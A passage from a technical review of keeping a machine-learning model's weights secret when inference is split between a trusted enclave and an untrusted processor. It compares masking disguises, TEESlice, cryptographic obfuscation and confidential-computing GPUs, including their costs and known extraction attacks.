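$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 3 & -5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The secret matrix still has rank one, so the trusted machine does no extra work. The exposed matrix now has full rank, so it sends no nonzero input to zero. In a large matrix, the attacker would have to work out which 50 of 4096 components are fake. Neither SLIP paper considers this option. It may not protect the model, because the fake components point along directions that real inputs favour, which might help the attacker identify them.

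Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise for masked schemes. It mixes rows and columns so that each exposed column combines several original ones. Against the Collapse attack, it reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, about the same as query access gives. But one copy was still 16 points above its query-only baseline, and they did not test an attack designed for the new disguise. They do not claim that it is secure in general, which is sensible given how quickly earlier disguises were broken.

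Li and colleagues' TEESlice starts with a public model, leaves it unchanged on the untrusted processor, and trains small private additions that stay in the enclave. The exposed part is safe because anyone could already download it. Other designers train a model and then choose which part to hide, but by then the private information may have spread through all the weights. Li and colleagues report the same protection as running the whole model in the enclave, with about a tenth of the computation and no measurable loss of accuracy. This suits a company that adapts an open model, but it can't protect a foundation model that is itself the secret.

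Cryptographic obfuscation would in principle let an untrusted machine run a whole program without learning how it works, but it is far from practical. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate that a program computing only the logical AND of 32 bits would take 23.5 minutes to prepare, 11.6 gigabytes to store and 77 seconds to run.

Processors with built-in confidential computing make splitting unnecessary where they are available. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can isolate a computation from the machine's owner, so the whole model can run on them. The model's owner then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences against physical attacks, rather than the safety of a split. Zhou and colleagues list published attacks that extract weights by disturbing memory or watching the traffic between chips.

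Price and availability are also obstacles. Li and colleagues put an Nvidia H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024 and a consumer RTX 4090, which lacks confidential computing, at under $2,000. Confidential chips are therefore a realistic alternative for a model on rented servers, but not yet for one on a customer's laptop, which is the case SLIP was designed for.
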